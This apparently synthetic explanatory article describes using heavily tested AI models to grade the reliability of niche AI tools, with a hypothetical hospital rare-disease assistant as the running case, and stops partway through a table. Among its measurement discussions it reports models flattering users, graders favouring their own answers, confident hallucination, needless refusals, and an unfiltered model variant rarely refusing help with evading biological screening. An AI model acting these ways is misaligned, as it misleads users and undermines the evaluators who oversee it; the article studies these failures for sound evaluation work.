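# Using heavily evaluated AI models to grade the epistemic quality of less-tested AI tools

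## What proxy grading is and why it is used

Proxy grading means using a well-tested AI model to estimate how reliable a little-tested AI product is. In a hypothetical case, a hospital library is considering a subscription to an AI assistant that answers clinicians' questions about a group of rare metabolic diseases. The vendor built it by giving a leading general model its own instructions and connecting it to its own collection of papers. Nobody has published a test of the product, and neither of the hospital's two specialists in these diseases can spare the weeks it would take to check several hundred answers. But the library can send those answers to a leading general model that many outside groups have tested, and have it grade them.

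The assistant in this example is a niche tool, meaning a specialised or little-tested AI product, often a general model with added prompts, search and data. The model that marks it is the reference model, called a grader in that role. The library wants to know the assistant's epistemic quality, which is how well it helps a reader reach true and suitably confident beliefs. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) divides this property into parts such as calibration, clarity and freedom from bias. Ground truth is the answer established by an event, a document, a proof or qualified experts, independently of any grader. The practice as a whole has no settled name or founding paper. Its components come from separate work on model judges, forecasting and clinical evaluation.

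### Why few tools have a direct test

Experts who could mark the answers themselves are hard to recruit. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared three general models with OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool popular with American physicians. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians to find graders; 214 responded and 149 finished the survey, a completion rate of 1.2%. Their 1,156 comparisons covered 620 questions in 30 specialties, or about 21 questions per specialty, which Feng and colleagues warn is too few to estimate performance in any one specialty. A library interested in one group of rare diseases needs that kind of estimate. Testing narrow tools does not take much less expert work. *GastroGPT*, a report on a prototype assistant for gastroenterology, used 2,240 expert ratings to compare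 four models on ten simulated cases.

Products also change faster than researchers can test them. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, observed that clinical tools, unlike the leading general models, rarely face independent quantitative tests. Their own study began with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the general models. They submitted it on 1 December 2025 and had replaced all three with newer models by the time it appeared on 12 June 2026, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. It can also be hard to know which version of a niche tool a result describes. Feng and colleagues had no version number for the OpenEvidence they tested, so they could give only a date, 15 June 2026.

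Medicine is probably the better-studied part of the market. *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* (Spichak, 2026) describes three tools that assess scientific manuscripts: QED Science, Explore Science and Reviewer Three. In July 2026 the company behind QED Science used its tool to rank the past year's preprints and published the top 1%. To support the ranking, it gave subject experts 100 papers for which the tool's score conflicted with the prestige of the journal that eventually published them. The experts reached a confident verdict on 70 and sided with the tool on about 45 of those, or just over 64%. With so few papers, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from the low 50s to the mid-70s. The result suggests that the score is more reliable than journal prestige when the two conflict, but it doesn't show how often the tool's individual criticisms are correct, which a scientist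 revising a manuscript would need to know. One critic, the Berkeley researcher A. Sina Booeshaghi, ran the company's own white paper through the tool, and the paper scored 46 out of 100.

As the QED case suggests, many of the existing tests come from interested parties. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the physicians. It also accused the group behind the rival study of hiding a conflict of interest. Eric Oermann, a member of that group, replied that they had made the disclosures the journal and their institution required. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that smaller organisations with better incentives could specialise in publicly evaluating such tools, since this may cost less than building them. With proxy grading, a library can afford to do some of that work.

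### Models as judges

Using one model to grade another spread quickly from 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published an early systematic study of the practice, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and called it "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They gave six chatbots 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and 58 people, most of them graduate students, judged which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

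These figures measure agreement about which answer people preferred. People can prefer a fluent answer that is false, so 85% agreement does not measure how well GPT-4 could catch a false claim. A smaller test in the same paper examined this more directly. GPT-4 compared answers to ten maths problems, each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 attempts. It could solve some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answer it was shown had misled it.

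The model in that experiment is long obsolete, but the method became popular. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, cites a 2023 report from the software company LangChain in which AI judges accounted for 58% of the evaluations on LangChain's platform. AI judges are attractive because they are fast. A person may need hours to read a book before judging a summary of it, while a model needs seconds. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, though reliability varied considerably with the task, the marking scheme and the model.

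### The two links of the inference

A proxy grade depends on two steps, and either can fail. Researchers check the reference model against ground truth, and the reference model then grades the tool. For most answers, the library never directly checks whether the assistant is right, but infers it from the two steps together.

The first link holds only if the model has been tested on the job it is about to do. An exam score shows that a model can answer questions, but marking someone else's answers is a separate skill, as GPT-4's trouble with the maths problems shows. The tests also have to cover the right field, since a model with an excellent record in general medicine may have faced hardly any questions on the library's rare diseases. The record has to belong to the version in use, and the correct answers used for scoring have to come from a source other than another model's opinion. Otherwise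 the library's trust in one AI system rests on the judgement of another, which Forethought describes as a regress problem.

At the second link, the grader needs enough material to judge from, such as the papers that the assistant cites. Its marks must depend more on whether an answer is true than on how long or polished it is. The grader also must not make the same mistakes as the tool. Suppose the assistant runs on a model closely related to the grader, and both learned the same outdated dosing advice. The grader will then accept the error and give the library a high mark. Shared errors are mistakes that the grader and the tool make on the same items more often than they would by chance.

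Even when a grader is fairly accurate and gives a tool a high score, the tool's true accuracy can remain uncertain. Suppose the grader judges 85 of an assistant's 100 claims correctly, and accepts 85 of the 100 as true. The assistant made only 70 true claims if the grader's 15 errors were all false claims it accepted, but 100 if they were all true claims it rejected. To narrow this range, the library has to know which way the grader errs on this assistant's answers, which requires experts to mark some of those answers too.

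The study by Vishwanath and colleagues had both problems. Part of its first version relied on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria built by OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only grader, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the top performers. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee objected to this "epistemic circularity", because one company had supplied the test, the grader and a leading candidate, and no physician had checked the grades. Vishwanath and colleagues then used a majority vote of three models from three companies. They also had 12 physicians rate answers to 100 real clinical queries without knowing which system had written each answer. On a four-point scale, the general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, and the two clinical tools averaged 3.17 and 3.24. The original ranking did not change. The referee still thought the physicians' ratings should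 be the primary evidence and the HealthBench scores a supplement.

Feng and colleagues tested the second link more directly by giving three general models the same pairs of answers that their physicians had seen. The models and physicians generally ranked OpenEvidence first, but their rankings of the other systems differed. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and −1 a reversed one, average agreement with the physicians was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers much more highly than the physicians did. Pooling the three gave −0.067. These numbers are coarse because four systems make only six pairs, so swapping one pair moves a correlation by a third. The physicians also disagreed among themselves fairly often. Even so, a buyer who relied on GPT-5.5's full ranking would have done no better than one who used a random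 ranking.

The two groups of physicians reached opposite verdicts on OpenEvidence, which may be partly because their questions came from different sources. One study took its queries from a hospital's in-house version of ChatGPT, the other mainly from OpenEvidence's own users. The studies also differed in the number of graders and in how they scored answers, so nobody can yet say how much each difference contributed. A score earned on general medical questions may therefore not carry over to the questions the library's own clinicians ask.

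### Marking the answers or supplying a baseline

The library can use a reference model in two ways. It can ask the model to grade the assistant's answers, as in the studies above, or it can ask the model the same questions and use its replies as a baseline.

A baseline works best when the correct answers eventually become known. If both systems forecast whether a drug will win approval this year, the library can score both forecasts when the year ends. When no outcome will settle the question, the library has to treat the reference model's answers as correct, which penalises a tool whenever it is right and the reference model is wrong. Suppose the reference model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. An assistant that answered all 100 correctly would agree with it on only 80, while one that copied its answers, mistakes included, would agree on all 100 and score higher.

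Ozzie Gooen, founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, proposed a version of the baseline method in June 2024. He suggested packaging a simple AI forecasting system in a fixed version that anyone could run. A new system and the baseline would forecast the same questions at the same time from the same data, and the new system's grade would be its margin over the baseline. This margin could be measured as the average difference in Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The margin is useful because a raw Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions were. A score of 0.20 could be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another, and the baseline's score on the same set gives some idea which.

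Gooen also suggested that a standardised system could settle questions that have no clear-cut answer, such as whether a project "failed". People can agree in advance to accept the average verdict of one named system over 20 runs, and can test it beforehand on hypothetical evidence to learn what verdicts it tends to give. Their agreement settles the question but does not make the verdict correct. Both suggestions came from a self-described rough brainstorm and had no experiment to support them.

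Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, came closer to the idea of AI systems vetting one another. A reader had objected that strategic advice is hard to test and so hard to trust. Gooen replied with a list of "epistemic table stakes" that decent systems should come to meet:

- forecasts roughly as good as those of people on the forecasting site Metaculus who spend about ten hours on each question
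- few logical inconsistencies across extensive simulations
- warnings on claims that the user might not accept
- very low rates of invented facts
- extensive testing for bias in different situations
- extensive red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the system fail, by other top AI systems
- predictions of how well the system will hold up against better ones 10 to 40 years later
- full visibility of potential conflicts of interest

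Only the red-teaming item explicitly has another AI system do the examining. Several of the others call for outcomes, documents or disclosure. Gooen was also describing general advisers on strategy, so the list applies somewhat less directly to a hospital's disease assistant. The list does fit the library's position in one respect, because a mark from a reference model would be one piece of evidence among several.

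### Why the underlying model's record is not enough

An assistant that runs on a leading model still needs to be graded itself, because its prompts, search and data change what the model does. The model's reputation is therefore not enough, though a vendor may argue that it is.

In the maths test by Zheng and colleagues, changing only the prompts cut GPT-4's grading failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. The researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first, then showed it its own solution while it marked. A vendor's hidden instructions also change the prompt, and a buyer cannot tell from outside whether they help or hurt. The referee in the *Peer Review File* named other differences between a product and a bare model, including search behaviour, default answer length, safety filters and limits that cut answers short.

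Clinical results are mixed. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for its users, while Vishwanath and colleagues found that it performed worse than the general models. Neither study separates the effect of the added layers from that of the underlying model, so the size of the layers' effect is unknown and its direction evidently cannot be assumed.

Search needs especially careful testing in a tool like the library's. Tay, in *Better AI Search Rubrics*, argues that an AI search tool should pass an evaluation only if it can find and rank useful material, and that evaluators should test this with realistic queries. If the assistant's collection lacks last year's treatment trial, a strong underlying model may summarise the older evidence faultlessly and still give a clinician the wrong advice. The library therefore has to grade answers from the product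 as its clinicians would use it, even if that means typing the questions in by hand. Vishwanath and colleagues had to do this because the clinical tools they tested had no way to submit questions automatically.

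## Choosing what to measure

Before the hospital library sends anything to a grader, it has to decide what makes an answer good. The tests Forethought proposed in *Design Sketches* are a reasonable starting point. They cover loyalty to the tool's maker, resistance to flattering the user, calibration, clarity, thoroughness and precision. To test precision, an evaluator extracts every claim a careful reader could attribute to the answer and checks each one against sources.

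Forethought wrote its list with general models in mind. The list has no weights, pass marks or numbers of questions, and no rule for which tests a model may grade. It also omits search and covers factual accuracy only briefly. Forethought thinks stronger models may solve factual accuracy, but a buyer still doesn't know whether a particular niche tool is accurate.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggested measuring epistemic quality more directly, by testing whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI. This experiment requires volunteers rather than a grader, so most buyers will have to measure the components of epistemic quality instead.

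| Part | Test | Work left for a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare answers with known ones | None for multiple choice; otherwise, matching the answer to the known one |
| Calibration | Compare stated probabilities with known answers | None if the tool states percentages |
| Resistance to flattery | Ask the same question with the user leaning each way | Reading the stance of free-text answers |
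| Impartiality | Change only the company, party or product named | Reading the stance, or comparing the effort in two answers |
| Search | Count how many known papers the tool finds | None |
| Faithfulness of citations | Compare each claim with the passage cited | Deciding whether the passage supports the claim |
| Clarity | Look for vague, ambiguous or withdrawn claims | Most of it |
| Coverage | Compare the answer with a list of key points | Deciding whether each point is there |

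A grader is best kept for what can't be checked directly, because it adds its own errors to the result with each judgement. Anthropic's documentation similarly advises developers to use the fastest, most reliable and most scalable method, and puts grading by ordinary code first.

### Accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is the share of questions a tool answers correctly. This counts a wrong answer and "I don't know" as equally bad, though a clinician would much prefer the second. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions, adds two measures that separate the two. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. Its net index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100.

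GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in that study, at 39%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, which means about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and a net index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but had the highest net index, 4.8, because it more often declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

Models have improved a lot since then, but the most accurate model still isn't the one with the lowest hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net index of 67. The 12-point difference implies that it answered about 12 of every 100 questions wrong, or 57% of the 21 it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

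A tool can also be too cautious. One that declined every question would have scored 0 on the net index in 2025, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models. *Know2Guess* (2026) therefore counts needless refusals separately. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. The library can run the same check by mixing questions that are settled in the literature with questions that aren't.

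Grading these answers takes little expertise. Jackson and colleagues had a model compare each reply with a reference answer and sort it into correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right figure is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partly correct. The library can take its reference answers from drug labels, guidelines and trial reports. It should include some answers that changed recently, because *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns that fixed question sets don't show whether a system keeps up with new information.

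### Calibration

A calibration test needs stated probabilities and known answers. Given both, it needs only arithmetic. The Brier score works for answers as it does for forecasts. With p as the tool's stated confidence, and z as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average over N answers is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − z)²

Expected calibration error, or ECE, works on groups. The evaluator sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averages the gaps. Each band counts in proportion to n, the number of answers in it:

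ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share right − average confidence|

Lower is better for both. Suppose three tools give the same five answers, three right and two wrong, and differ only in the confidence they assign to each answer.

| | Result | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | right | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Answer 2 | right | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Answer 3 | wrong | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Answer 4 | right | 60% | 60% | 80% |
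| Answer 5 | wrong | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Brier score | | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| ECE | | 0.18 | 0 | 0.24 |

Tool A's squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.27. Two of its three answers at 90% confidence were right (67%), a gap of 23 points. One of its two answers at 60% confidence was right (50%), a gap of 10 points. Weighting these gaps by 3/5 and 2/5 gives an ECE of 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18.

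Tool B has a perfect ECE because it always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to doubt. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) points out this weakness of ECE. Tool C is the most useful of the three and has the worst ECE. ECE also depends on how the evaluator divides answers into confidence bands. Putting all of Tool C's answers in one band would lower its ECE from 0.24 to 0, because its average confidence equals its accuracy.

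The Brier score avoids both problems. It has no bands, and a tool can achieve its best expected score only by stating the true probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains how to split the score into one component for miscalibration and another for failing to separate right answers from wrong ones. For Tool A, the two components are about 0.04 and 0.23, so its overconfidence is the smaller problem.

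Accuracy should still appear beside both numbers. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that Llama 3's ECE was worst in Chinese, but its Brier score there was nearly its best outside English because it gave low confidence to answers that were mostly wrong. The number of questions also matters, because even a perfectly calibrated tool that gives ten answers at 90% confidence will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time. A calibration test with 30 questions, like the one in the 2026 benchmark design *epistemic-bench*, therefore provides little information about any one confidence band.

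Many niche tools never state their confidence as a percentage. The library can ask for one, but clinicians will normally see only the prose. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities can still sound equally certain about everything. It is probably better to have a grader estimate how confident each answer would sound to a reader, then calculate the Brier score from those estimates. This differs from the "faithful calibration" measured in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), which compares a model's wording with its internal confidence. A tool could score well on that measure while expressing great confidence in a wrong dose, as long as its internal confidence was equally high.

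### Flip tests for flattery and bias

In a flip test, the evaluator asks two versions of a question that differ only in an irrelevant detail and compares the answers. Nobody has to know the right answer, which makes the method attractive for questions about rare diseases.

To test for flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, the library could ask the assistant about a treatment once as a clinician who favours it and once as one who doubts it. If the assistant has to answer yes or no, a short script can count how often its answer changes. The *epistemic-bench* design also counts how often a model abandons a correct answer, since that harms the user more than swapping one error for another.

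Shifts in free-text answers are usually a matter of degree. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured these shifts in 18 models, using 349 claims and 32 prompts per claim that ranged from sceptical to credulous. For each prompt and each reply, two grader models estimated what a person expressing that view would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim were true. The graders had to interpret the text but not judge the claim.

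The score is the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, multiplied by 100. Botas and colleagues calculated it in log-odds, a scale on which moving from 95% to 99% is a much larger change than moving from 50% to 55%. Among flagship models in August 2026, GLM-5.2 had the highest score in conversation, 28. At that slope, a model that answers 50% when the user seems to believe 50% would answer about 40% if the user seemed to believe 20%, and about 60% if the user seemed to believe 80%. Claude Fable 5 scored 1, indistinguishable from zero.

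Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task instead of asking a question. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. Botas and colleagues give the example of a doctor who says a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. A library that tests a tool only with questions would miss this kind of failure, so its test should include requests for letters and summaries that rest on a doubtful premise.

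The graders' readings of the replies correlated at 0.77 with the consensus of human readers. Changing the grader left the ranking of models mostly the same but changed their scores. One grader, used alone, gave task scores 6 to 34 points higher than the other, so two tools' scores are comparable only if the same graders produced them. A tool that never changes its answer also does well on this test. The library can detect such tools by adding a few pairs in which the user supplies a real new finding and the answer should change.

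Bias tests change a name instead of the user's opinion. In *epistemic-bench*, the evaluator attributes the same statement to the model's maker, its rivals and a neutral body. For the disease assistant, the library might swap the manufacturers of two drugs. It should leave everything else unchanged, including the trial results, because if one drug has better evidence, the assistant would be wrong to treat both equally.

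A grader has more to check when measuring political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides on 150 topics. A grader compared the depth, engagement and evidence in each pair of replies, and separately recorded refusals and whether a reply acknowledged the other side. As graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed in 85%. Yet according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, so evaluators have to write down which failures count.

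Comparing the prose can also miss bias in the choice of sources. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* leaves web search out of its test because separate systems find and select the sources. In a literature assistant, a vendor's commercial ties could do the most damage at this step. The library can check by counting whose papers the assistant retrieves for neutral questions.

### Search, citations, clarity and coverage

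Tay suggests testing a search tool by running a query on a topic whose relevant papers are already known and counting how many appear near the top. If 8 of 20 known papers are in the first 30 results, recall is 40%. The reference list of a review article can supply the known papers, though a tool that finds the review may just copy its references. When a paper is missing, searching for it by title shows whether the collection lacks it or the tool ranked it too low. Tay finds that even five well-chosen queries can reveal a lot if some are hard, since most decent tools do well on broad topics with settled vocabulary.

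A script can confirm that a cited paper exists and that a quoted sentence appears in it. Deciding whether the passage supports the assistant's claim requires a reader. A grader can do this with the claim and the passage side by side, which is much easier than judging the claim from memory.

However, a claim can be supported by its sources and still be false, as the missing treatment trial showed. Marchal and colleagues observe that current evaluations focus on whether claims trace back to sources and whether the citations are correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a separate check that the sources are authoritative, not just the first ones retrieved. The library should likewise record faithfulness and accuracy separately, because an unfaithful summary calls for better summarising, while a faithful but inaccurate one calls for better papers.

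Clarity is harder to measure. The *epistemic-bench* design counts vague words and claims retracted within the same answer, but doesn't penalise words such as "probably" that convey a real degree of confidence. Code can't easily distinguish an evasive "may" from one that the evidence requires.

The same project turns Forethought's idea of precision into a scoring rule. Each claim gets 1 point if it is verifiably true, 0.5 if it is true but ambiguous, 0 if its truth can't be established, and −1 if a reader could take it as false. The grader has to find implied claims as well as judge them, and *epistemic-bench* withholds the score until the grader passes a validation check.

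To measure coverage, experts list the key points before anyone sees the answers, and the grader checks each answer for those points. The same list can be used for every tool and every new version, so this makes better use of the library's two specialists' time than having them mark whole answers. The specialists may disagree about what belongs on the list, which also depends on the user's purpose. Forethought favours breadth for a search and balanced, representative points for a summary.

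### One score or several

A single number makes it easier to choose a tool and to publish results, and Forethought wants leaderboards that journalists can use. The *epistemic-bench* design gives an unweighted average of its seven measures, with a warning that the average can hide a serious weakness.

Tay thinks a universal score is usually a mistake because users need different things. A librarian working on a systematic review must be able to repeat a search exactly, while an undergraduate writing an essay may hardly care about that. Weighting all criteria equally is also a choice, and in many evaluation schemes it leaves search, the main purpose of a search tool, with only 20 to 25% of the total score. Tay's own draft scheme sets the weights by the user's role and makes some criteria gates, so a tool that fails any of them is rejected regardless of its other scores. In one example, a tool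 fails because half or fewer of its top results are relevant.

One argument for gates is that an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one tool scores 90 on six measures and 30 on faithful citations, and another scores 80 on all seven. The first has the higher average, 81 to 80, even though a clinician shouldn't rely on its citations.

Even a score for a single quality includes a judgement about how much wrong answers matter. The net index in *AA-Omniscience* subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. A tool with 79 right and 12 wrong scores 67, while a more cautious tool with 60 right and 2 wrong scores 58. If a hospital decides that a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right answer does good, the scores become 19 and 50, and the cautious tool ranks higher.

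A combined score is defensible once the evaluator has specified who the user is and how much harm each kind of error does, which isn't possible for a score meant for everyone. The library should therefore report each part separately and set minimum scores for accuracy, search and faithful citations. If several tools pass, it can combine each tool's scores using published weights chosen for its own clinicians.

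Gates need enough data to be reliable. When an evaluator judges only the first ten results of one query, a single paper changes the share of relevant results by ten percentage points, which can decide whether a borderline tool passes. The library should average over several queries and retest any tool that scores close to the threshold.

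## Checking that a reference model can grade in the tool's field

Several of the library's measures depend on a grader, so the library must check whether the model it is considering can grade answers about rare metabolic diseases. Most published tests of the leading models measure something other than grading, even though these models have long public records and colleagues may call them "fully evaluated".

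### What "fully evaluated" can mean

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is a typical case. OpenAI's safety report for it, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the model's biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities, its ability to improve AI systems, and its safeguards. Outside groups tested some of the same areas. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biology that people could misuse, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers breaking into a simulated company network. A buyer can use these reports to judge how dangerous the model might be, but not to learn how often it would accept a wrong dose.

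Developers also publish scores for skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page of an earlier model, reports 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. Such scores depend on the set-up as well as the model. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

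A single model name can cover several systems. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

High general scores don't guarantee good results on ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capability.

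| What the public record usually shows | What the library still has to find out |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of broad fields such as general medicine | Knowledge of this group of rare diseases |
| Skill at answering questions | Skill at marking another system's answers |
| Results in the tester's set-up | Results with the library's own instructions and documents |
| Capacity for dangerous tasks | How often the model accepts false medical claims |
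| Performance on a benchmark's material | Performance on this assistant's answers |

No model is fully evaluated for every purpose. A model can be called fully evaluated for grading a particular tool if experts have marked a random sample of the tool's answers, the model has marked the same sample using the version and instructions that will be used for the actual grading, and the evaluator knows how often the model accepted false claims and rejected true ones.

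### Answering well and marking well

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

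Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. They got this figure by checking the preferred choices against scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. A more usual calculation, restricted to pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. On the 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with experienced researchers.

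Part of the problem was the order of the proposals, since swapping them changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A grader with this weakness might overrate a disease assistant that gives direct but wrong answers.

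TASTE doesn't show that a leading model would be nearly useless as the library's grader. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing, so the "right" choice was only the one that experienced researchers preferred, and they agreed with one another just 53% of the time before discussion. A commenter on the TASTE post also objected that people and models had too little to work with. By the commenter's count, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used little reasoning and couldn't search the web. TASTE is more relevant to the library's looser measures, such as whether an answer is clear or gives the important points enough space, than to checking a drug dose, which has a right answer that a grader can look up.

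Other evidence suggests that the models best at a task aren't always the best at judging it. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) introduces TASTE-BENCH, an unrelated test despite its name, in which a model sees a partly finished task and chooses between two ways to continue. Of 11 models, GPT-5.5 came 8th on a well-known coding test and 2nd on TASTE-BENCH, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came 5th on the coding test and 10th on TASTE-BENCH. Across all 11, the two sets of scores were positively correlated, but the 95% interval for the correlation ran from 0.04 to 0.89. A strong coding record is therefore some evidence of good judgement, but how much is still unknown.

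### Mistaking form for reliability

A grader can also agree with experts for poor reasons. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), later published as *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues had six models label 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a service that rates sites on editorial standards, transparency and accuracy.

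The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. Models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. An average over all the sites would have hidden this.

Loru and colleagues then gave the models only each site's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash still reached an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.86 with the homepage text. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is the best score.) GPT-4o mini reached 0.77 from the address and 0.79 with the text, so the page made very little difference to its verdicts.

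The models also listed keywords to explain their labels. They gave terms such as "local news" and "data-driven" for reliable sites, and the names of politicians and controversial topics for unreliable ones. Keywords that summarised a site's content overlapped much more between the two groups. Loru and colleagues conclude that the models confuse the form of language with reliability.

This is suggestive, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. A site's reputation is also legitimate evidence, and a person who recognised the address would use it too. Some of the errors may reflect missing material, since a homepage shows little about who owns a site or how it corrects mistakes. But a new disease assistant has no reputation for a grader to recall, and its answers will probably sound as measured as a medical review whether or not they are right.

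*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) generalises the worry, arguing that language models only continue text in plausible ways and that larger models become more convincing without gaining any access to truth. A score of 98% on FrontierMath is some evidence against this theory, because a plausible tone doesn't help there. The library doesn't need to settle the dispute, because it can measure how often the grader is wrong. But its test should include fluent, well-organised answers that are false, since a grader that relies on tone would do well on everything else.

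### Marking questions the grader cannot answer

Experts and graders will sometimes agree by luck, so studies of graders often report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for this. With p₀ as the observed share of agreement and pₑ as the share expected by chance, it is:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each side labels claims "true" and "false". If two people each label 90% of claims "true" without reading them, they will agree on 82% of the claims (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and their kappa will be about 0.

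Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, used kappa to test whether a model can mark answers to questions it can't answer itself. They collected 1,200 answers by six models to 200 questions in maths, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts marked each answer against an expert's solution, counting it as wrong if it contained any mistake. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then marked the remaining answers under three conditions: with no answer key, with a key the grader had written itself, and with a key written by a person.

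The table shows the kappa between grader and analysts for two of those models, with separate values for the questions the grader had answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

| Answer key | GPT-4o, had answered correctly | GPT-4o, had answered wrongly | Llama 3.3 70B, had answered correctly | Llama 3.3 70B, had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Grader's own | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
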